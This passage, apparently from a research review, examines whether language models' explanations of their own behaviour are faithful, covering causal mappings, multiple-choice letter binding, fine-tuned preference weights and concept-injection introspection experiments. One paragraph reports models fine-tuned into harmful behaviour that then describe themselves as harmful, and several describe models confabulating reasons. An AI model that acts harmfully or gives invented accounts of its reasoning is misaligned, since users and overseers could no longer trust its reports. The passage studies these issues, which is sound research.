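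Another remedy is to test the mapping on material outside its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the accuracy of their flexible mapping fell sharply. This test is useful because a real mechanism for choosing names should work for new ones, but it is incomplete, since the false matches also held for new sentences with familiar names.

Even a simple linear mapping can find something that isn't there. Suppose the network that adds three numbers really does add *b* and *c* first. One of its layers holds *a*, *c* and the sum *b* + *c*. It then adds *a* to that sum and never uses its separate copy of *c* again. An investigator who hopes to find *a* + *b* can construct it from these numbers:

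*a* + *b* = *a* + (*b* + *c*) − *c*

She repeats the earlier swap, setting this quantity to 30 while keeping *a* at 1 and *c* at 3. Her mapping therefore has to change *b* + *c* from 5 to 32. The network adds 1 and outputs 33, just as it would if it had added *a* and *b* first. The same happens with any other numbers, so the wrong account gets a perfect score. Her mapping works only because it relies on a copy of *c* that the network doesn't use.

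Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found similar false matches in language models. A parasite feature joins two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates inputs by some property and another that changes the output. For example, the researchers imagine an English model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but affects nothing. A linear mapping can join this neuron to the direction that makes a verb singular or plural. Swaps then make it look as if the person's gender decides between "is" and "are".

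In that example, we can expose the mistake by changing "man" to "woman", because the verb stays the same. A false account of addition would be harder to catch, since it can predict every sum correctly. The researchers found parasite features in two-digit addition as well as in grammatical agreement. Suppose one direction in a model separates sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and another raises the answer by ten. If a mapping joins them, the model will seem to have a carry even if the two directions are normally unconnected.

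Some researchers would reply that a mapping is useful if it lets us predict and control the output, whatever route the effect takes through the network. That is a good reason to use the mapping to steer a model, but not to accept a self-explanation, which is about what the model did without intervention.

Several conditions together make a false match less likely. Geiger and colleagues describe three that philosophers use to decide whether part of a system represents something: the part must contain the relevant information, the system must use that information, and the part must be capable of being wrong. The last condition suggests a test for the carry. If the supposed carry is sometimes wrong when the model adds without any intervention, and the answer is then out by ten, the model probably uses it. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that also requires investigators to justify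 leaving out the rest of the network. The location of each variable matters too. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement between a network and an account under intervention need not show where the network represents each variable.

### What "I picked B" refers to

A model that answers a multiple-choice question has to choose an option and produce that option's letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied these two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Some of their questions were about school science, and others were trivial, such as asking for an object's colour after stating that it was white.

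They used probing classifiers to look for the model's choice at different points in the prompt. Right after the last option, the choice was already easy to read from the middle layers. Near where the answer letter would go, it became easy to read only in later layers.

To test whether these signals concerned the option or its letter, the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in order. Suppose "white" is the first option and its label changes from A to C. After the last option, the classifiers still identified the first position as the winner but failed to predict C. Near the answer, they predicted C and no longer tracked the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first select an option by its content and then attach the letter.

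The evidence for this order is stronger than the evidence that the early choice controls the answer. Patching the early signal had almost no effect on the letter. Patching had a large effect only at the opening bracket just before the answer. The model may transfer its choice by a route that the patch missed, or the classifier may have picked up something that only accompanies the choice.

Another experiment suggests that choosing an option and finding its letter may not be cleanly separate stages. The researchers patched a signal, found at the end of each option, that indicates whether the option is correct. In Llama, this recovered 75 to 87 percent of the difference between two runs when they matched the options by letter, but none of it when they matched them by content. The pattern in Qwen was similar but weaker. So the letters seem to be involved before the final step.

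Still, the distinction helps show what an explanation is about. "I picked B because the object is white" normally explains why the model chose "white" rather than "grey". If so, the relevant mechanism is the one that compares the options, and the step that finds the matching letter matters only if it goes wrong. For example, a model could select "white" but output the letter for "grey". Its explanation might then correctly describe the selection but not explain the answer the user saw.

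Models may also choose an answer because of its letter rather than its content. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research showing that some models favour particular labels, such as A. An investigator can test for this without access to the model's internals by moving "white" from B to D. If the model switches to D, its choice follows the content. If it stays with B, the whiteness of the object can't explain the answer.

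The expert cue in earlier sections has the same ambiguity. Telling the model that an expert chose C might lead it to favour that option when it compares them. It might instead only make the letter C more likely at the last step, in which case the model could have favoured B on its merits and still answered C. The investigator could compare the usual cue with one that quotes the expert's option without naming its letter. Wong and colleagues didn't study such cues, and they caution that models may work differently when they have to explain themselves.

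### Fixing the claim before looking inside

As with tests on the prompt, an investigator should specify the claim before looking inside the model. This means deciding at what level to read the explanation, how its words map to parts of the model, and what result would refute it.

At this level, a description of Claude's sum might be that the model records whether the ones digits add up to ten or more and uses this to get the first digit of the answer. This is more specific than "the model added correctly" but less specific than "the model added the ones before the tens".

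The investigator then chooses what kind of mapping to allow, such as a rotation of the activations at one layer. She fits it on some sums and tests it on others with different digits. She should repeat the whole procedure on a model with random weights, and again with an account she knows is false, such as that the model carries whenever the first number is even. If either control scores about as well as the real test, the mapping is too flexible for the real score to support the explanation.

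The rival accounts must lead to different predictions. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" doesn't distinguish them, because both pairs of digits carry a 1, so the school method also changes 1995 to 1998. Replacing "6 plus 9" with "2 plus 1" is better because the new sum is too small to carry. The table shows the predicted results for 36 + 59.

| Account | What the last-digit features hold | Predicted answer |
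|---|---|---|
| School method | The whole sum of the ones, including any carry | 83 |
| School method | Only the digit to write down, with the carry stored elsewhere | 93 |
| Parallel paths | Only the last digit, with the rough size on another path | 93 |

If the model answers 83, the explanation has passed a demanding test. If it answers 93, an investigator who hasn't fixed the mapping can say that the carry must be stored elsewhere and that the explanation is still true. She may be right, but that is a new claim and needs its own test. She would have to identify the part that stores the carry and predict that changing only that part's value, from 1 to 0, makes the model answer 85.

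## Training models whose causes are known in advance

An investigator who wants to know whether Claude carried the 1 has to find a carry inside the model before she can change it. She can avoid that search by training a cause into a model herself and then asking the model about it. Because she already knows the cause, she can check the model's explanation against it.

Researchers usually plant causes by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to take risks or avoid them. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although no training example had described them that way. But a model that only has to choose between two tendencies will often be right by luck. Plunkett and colleagues planted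 causes that are much harder to guess.

### Five random weights for Macbeth

The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character faced one kind of decision. For example, Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and for each character the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

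Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for quiet and −60 for ceiling height, and two condos are equal in every other respect. Condo A scores 0.9 on both attributes, which gives it 72 − 54, or 18. Condo B scores 0.5 for quiet and 0.1 for ceiling height, which gives it 40 − 6, or 34, so Macbeth chooses condo B.

The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and fitted weights to their answers, much as Morris and colleagues did with people. The fitted weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

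The researchers then asked the models to make further decisions for each character, but to report only how heavily they had weighted each attribute. They asked in separate conversations, which contained no choices from which the models could infer the weights. The table shows how closely the reported weights matched those fitted to the fine-tuned models' choices.

| Reports compared with the fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
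|---|---|---|
| Planted weights, reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Planted weights, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Planted weights, after training on reports as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unplanted weights, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Unplanted weights, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, did little or no better than chance, so common sense can't explain the 0.54 and 0.50.

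The researchers trained the models to report by showing them the planted weights of half the characters, testing them on the other half, and then swapping the halves. A model that learned to report the planted weights perfectly would still have scored only 0.84 or 0.87, because its choices didn't follow those weights exactly. The scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are therefore close to the most this training could be expected to achieve.

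But a model may have learned facts about Macbeth rather than about itself. Anyone who studied 50 of his choices could conclude that he dislikes high ceilings. Since both models learned from the same 5,000 choices, each could have served as an outside observer of the other. If GPT-4o's reports were closer to its own fitted weights than to GPT-4o-mini's, that would be some evidence of knowledge an outsider lacks. Plunkett and colleagues don't report this comparison.

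### Weights that nobody planted

The last two rows of the table show results for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. These characters were not in the training on choices, so the models had to infer what they would like. Training on reports about the original characters also made the models' reports about the new ones more accurate, so the models had learned more than the original characters' weights.

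For these weights, however, the ground truth is again a fitted model. The researchers could check the fitting for Macbeth against numbers they had chosen, but they had no such check for Jean Valjean. The language model may have used a shortcut that the fitting didn't allow for, such as rejecting any cereal with too much sugar. Training on thousands of choices that followed weighted sums may also have encouraged it to choose that way for new characters, which would make its choices easier to fit and describe.

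Common-sense guessing is also a bigger problem here, because the weights are no longer random. An outsider might guess fairly accurately what GPT-4o thinks Jean Valjean wants for breakfast. Report training may have taught the models to express such guesses on a scale from −100 to 100, without giving them any better access to how they choose. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test how well another model, trained on the same reports, predicts GPT-4o's weights.

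*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour and found two further complications. The first, which Cheah and colleagues had also faced, was that the training changed the behaviour the models were learning to describe. The second was that the training made the models more typical on one set of questions about discrimination, so predictions based on the average behaviour of several models improved along with the models' self-reports. The paper therefore counts as self-knowledge only the improvement in self-reports beyond the improvement in those average-based predictions. Plunkett and colleagues describe fitting weights to choices made both before and after report training, which helps with the first complication but not the second.

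### Comparing a model with trained outsiders

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* did train outsiders. Besides the patching results described earlier, the paper reports that its models learned to predict how removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of explanations that were right about both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

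| Intervention and model explained | Trained to explain itself | Other model trained to explain it | Itself, without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Patching Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removing a hint from Qwen3-8B's prompt | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removing a hint from Llama-3.1-8B's prompt | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Each model explained its own patching results better than the other model did, and this advantage extended to hints, even though the other model had learned from the same results and is about the same size. Without the training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6 percent of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, though removing it did change the answer in about two thirds of the test questions.

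Qwen3-8B's advantage over Llama in the hint task may come from ignoring the hint and answering the question. A correct explanation always includes the answer Qwen would give without the hint. Qwen can produce that answer directly, whereas Llama has to learn where Qwen tends to go wrong. If the answer differs from the hint, Qwen can also guess that the hint changed its choice, since it usually followed hints. The advantage is real and might benefit a user, but it doesn't require Qwen to observe how the hint affected it.

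The patching results have a similar weakness. When the researchers hid the inserted activation from Qwen3-8B, it still scored 59.9 percent, above Llama's 54.1 percent with the activation. So most of Qwen's lead didn't depend on reading the activation it was supposed to explain. About half of the patches left the answer unchanged, and for those the model could succeed by predicting no change.

In another task, models described which kinds of text activate a given feature of Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored the trained Llama-3.1-8B at 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B at 70.3. But the older Llama-3-8B, whose activations were very similar to Llama-3.1-8B's, scored 77.0, which is not reliably different from Llama-3.1-8B's score. Llama-3.1-70B, much larger but less similar internally, scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first trained it to translate the smaller model's activations into its own.

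These results suggest that a model explains itself well because the explainer is similar to the model being explained. A closely related model can have much the same advantage, so outperforming a distantly related model doesn't show that a model has information about itself that no other model could have. The best comparison would be with a near-copy that differs only in the cause under investigation.

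The answer key was less reliable for the features than for the hints. The answers for the hints came from reruns, while those for the features were descriptions written by an automated procedure. The researchers examined 100 explanations that the judge had scored at zero and attributed only about 27 to the explainer's mistakes and about 43 to poor descriptions in the answer key.

These explainers also differ from a model that explains its own answers. The researchers kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so the trained Qwen3-8B was describing the version of itself from before this training. The paper acknowledges that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

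### Adding a thought

An experimenter can also plant a cause temporarily, without training the model. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He obtained a pattern for "bread", for example, by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during a different conversation.

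In that conversation, the model was told that a researcher might inject a thought, and was asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey counted a success only if the model said it had detected a thought, identified it correctly, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written about bread, for example, might have inferred the injected thought from its own text.

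Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength, and less often at others. The versions of Claude released to the public gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Models that had not been trained as assistants gave many false alarms, and none did better than chance overall.

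Lindsey tested two simple explanations for the successes. An injection might make a model say yes to anything, but the same patterns didn't increase the rate of yes answers to unrelated questions. An injection might also make the model more likely to mention bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it an opportunity to do so. Lindsey therefore gave it another opportunity, by inviting it to name any concept if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18 percent.

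Most of these trials test whether a model can report a state, but another experiment comes closer to testing whether it can explain a choice. Lindsey forced the model to reply "bread" to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When he added the pattern for "bread" to its activations before the reply, it was more likely to say it had intended the word, and it sometimes invented a reason. Adding the pattern only after the reply had no similar effect.

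This is good evidence that the model used earlier activations when assessing its own intentions. But the experimenter had inserted both the word and the apparent intention, so the model's claim to have chosen the word was false. A report can therefore draw on a model's internal states and still be wrong about what caused the model's behaviour.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Other researchers have repeated the main result. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues report moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that at least five groups took up the question within months, and that their work shows models detect an injection much more reliably than they identify it. It also warns that an injection can make models more inclined to answer yes.

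*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports the largest replication among these studies, with 821 concepts and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the layers with the highest rates, Qwen detected an injection in 53.9 percent of trials and Llama in 31.7 percent, but they identified the concept in at most 13.9 and 12.9 percent. These rates exclude garbled and off-topic answers. There were no false alarms, but only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama had no injection.

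"Apple" made up 75 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly but can't identify it, so they guess a common, concrete word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves. If someone injects "bread" and the model reports a thought about apples, it may be correct that it detected something, even though it confabulated what it was.

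Two of their other experiments support separating detection from identification. When they made the model say the injected word before the question, identification improved more than detection. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept less often. This drop was significant only when they injected the concept at middle and later layers, not at layers 20 to 40, which include the layer where detection was strongest. Some information about the concept therefore survived at layers 20 to 40, though it may have influenced the model's words without the model recognising it.

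The answers to their control questions also weaken the evidence for detection. At many layers, a model with an injected concept was about as likely to say yes when asked whether a *different* model had received one as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen said yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often about its own injected thoughts, so a bias toward saying yes doesn't fully explain its answers. But Lederman and Mahowald withdrew an earlier claim that the gap between questions about itself and questions about others showed direct access. They had used a longer prompt for the questions about others, and longer prompts about the model itself also lowered the rate of yes answers.

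Singh and colleagues accept that detection can be accurate but doubt that it involves the model representing its own states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on reading one's own output, and isn't just the injected word leaking into the answer. This definition is reasonable, but a general ability to notice that something is odd would be little help in checking a self-explanation, because it doesn't tell a model why it chose option C.

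### Does planting a cause change the result?

Planted causes may be easier to report than natural ones. Macbeth's preferences consist of five labelled numbers and a simple rule, demonstrated 50 times. A bias that a model picked up from billions of pages of text may not have such a simple description. The transfer to Jean Valjean's cereals partly addresses this concern, but it involved the same kind of decision and the same form of report.

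Planting can also make a cause harder to report. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. The model's compliance with these constraints rose from 4 to 90 percent, but its score for stating them fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. When the model didn't have to list them all on request, it did better, and its self-reports were more accurate than a probing classifier. So a failure to report a planted cause may depend on how the investigator asks. Because planting can raise or lower accuracy, we can't infer from these experiments how often models are right about causes that nobody planted.

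Another objection is that report training teaches a skill the model didn't have, and it can. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to name injected concepts that weren't used in its training. Singh and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa in which a fine-tuned Qwen model detected 95.5 percent of injections with no false alarms. If the goal is trustworthy explanations, it doesn't matter whether the skill is new, as long as it works on causes outside the training. But results from before report training, such as Plunkett's 0.54 and 0.50 or Lindsey's 20 percent, are better evidence of what ordinary models can report about themselves.

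Those correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 were measured after the models had been trained on choices. Plunkett and colleagues concede that learning to choose like Macbeth could also have taught the models what to say about Macbeth's weights. Their reports would then be accurate without drawing on the process that produces the choices.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on the same 100 characters and compared two saved versions of one model with 32 billion weights. The later version was only modestly better at choosing, with a score of 0.92, but its reports were far more faithful, with a score of 0.83. Neither version had been trained in reporting. This is some evidence that a model can learn to choose in a certain way before it can accurately report how it chooses.

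The paper also removed the weights added by fine-tuning, layer by layer. The later version's choices began to get worse five or six layers earlier than the other version's. The paper suggests that a model can report its preferences only once they are represented in the right place. This fits the idea that choices and reports share a source, but the later version was also trained for longer, and the extra training could have taught it to report its preferences separately.

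*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned into harmful behaviour described themselves as more harmful, and that their descriptions shifted back after further training made them safer. Each round of training might have changed the behaviour and the description independently, so the reversal doesn't settle whether the descriptions depended on the behaviour.

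### Same choice, different cause

To separate these possibilities, an investigator would have to change the planted cause without training the model again. She could start with an open-weight model that accurately reports its preferences, and find an edit to its activations that reverses the relative importance of two attributes. Suppose Macbeth normally cares much more about quiet than about natural light. With the edit, the model chooses as though he cared more about light. She confirms this by fitting attribute weights to a new set of choices.

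She then runs two tests. In the first, she keeps the edit in place throughout and asks for Macbeth's weights in a new conversation. In the second, she applies the edit only while the model chooses between two condos, then removes it and asks which attribute counted more in that choice. Here she uses pairs in which one condo is both quieter and lighter, so the model picks it with or without the edit.

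| Where the report comes from | Edit in place throughout | Edit only during the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A separate memory of what to say about Macbeth | Report still favours quiet | Report still favours quiet |
| A stored preference that also guides the choice | Report switches to light | Report still favours quiet |
| The calculation behind this particular choice | Report still favours quiet, unless the model works out a choice before reporting | Report switches to light |

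The second test does not require a good outside observer. The question, the condos and the chosen option are the same with and without the edit, so nobody could tell from the text alone which attribute had mattered. If the model can tell, it must have used the activations left over from its choice.

The investigator would need a matched control, such as an edit of the same size that does not change the fitted weights. She should also reverse the roles of the attributes for half the characters. Otherwise, a model that answers "light" whenever it detects something unusual, as Qwen answers "apple", would appear to have identified why it chose the condo. If the report never switches, the edit may have left no trace that the model could detect, so the result would not rule out self-knowledge of other choices.
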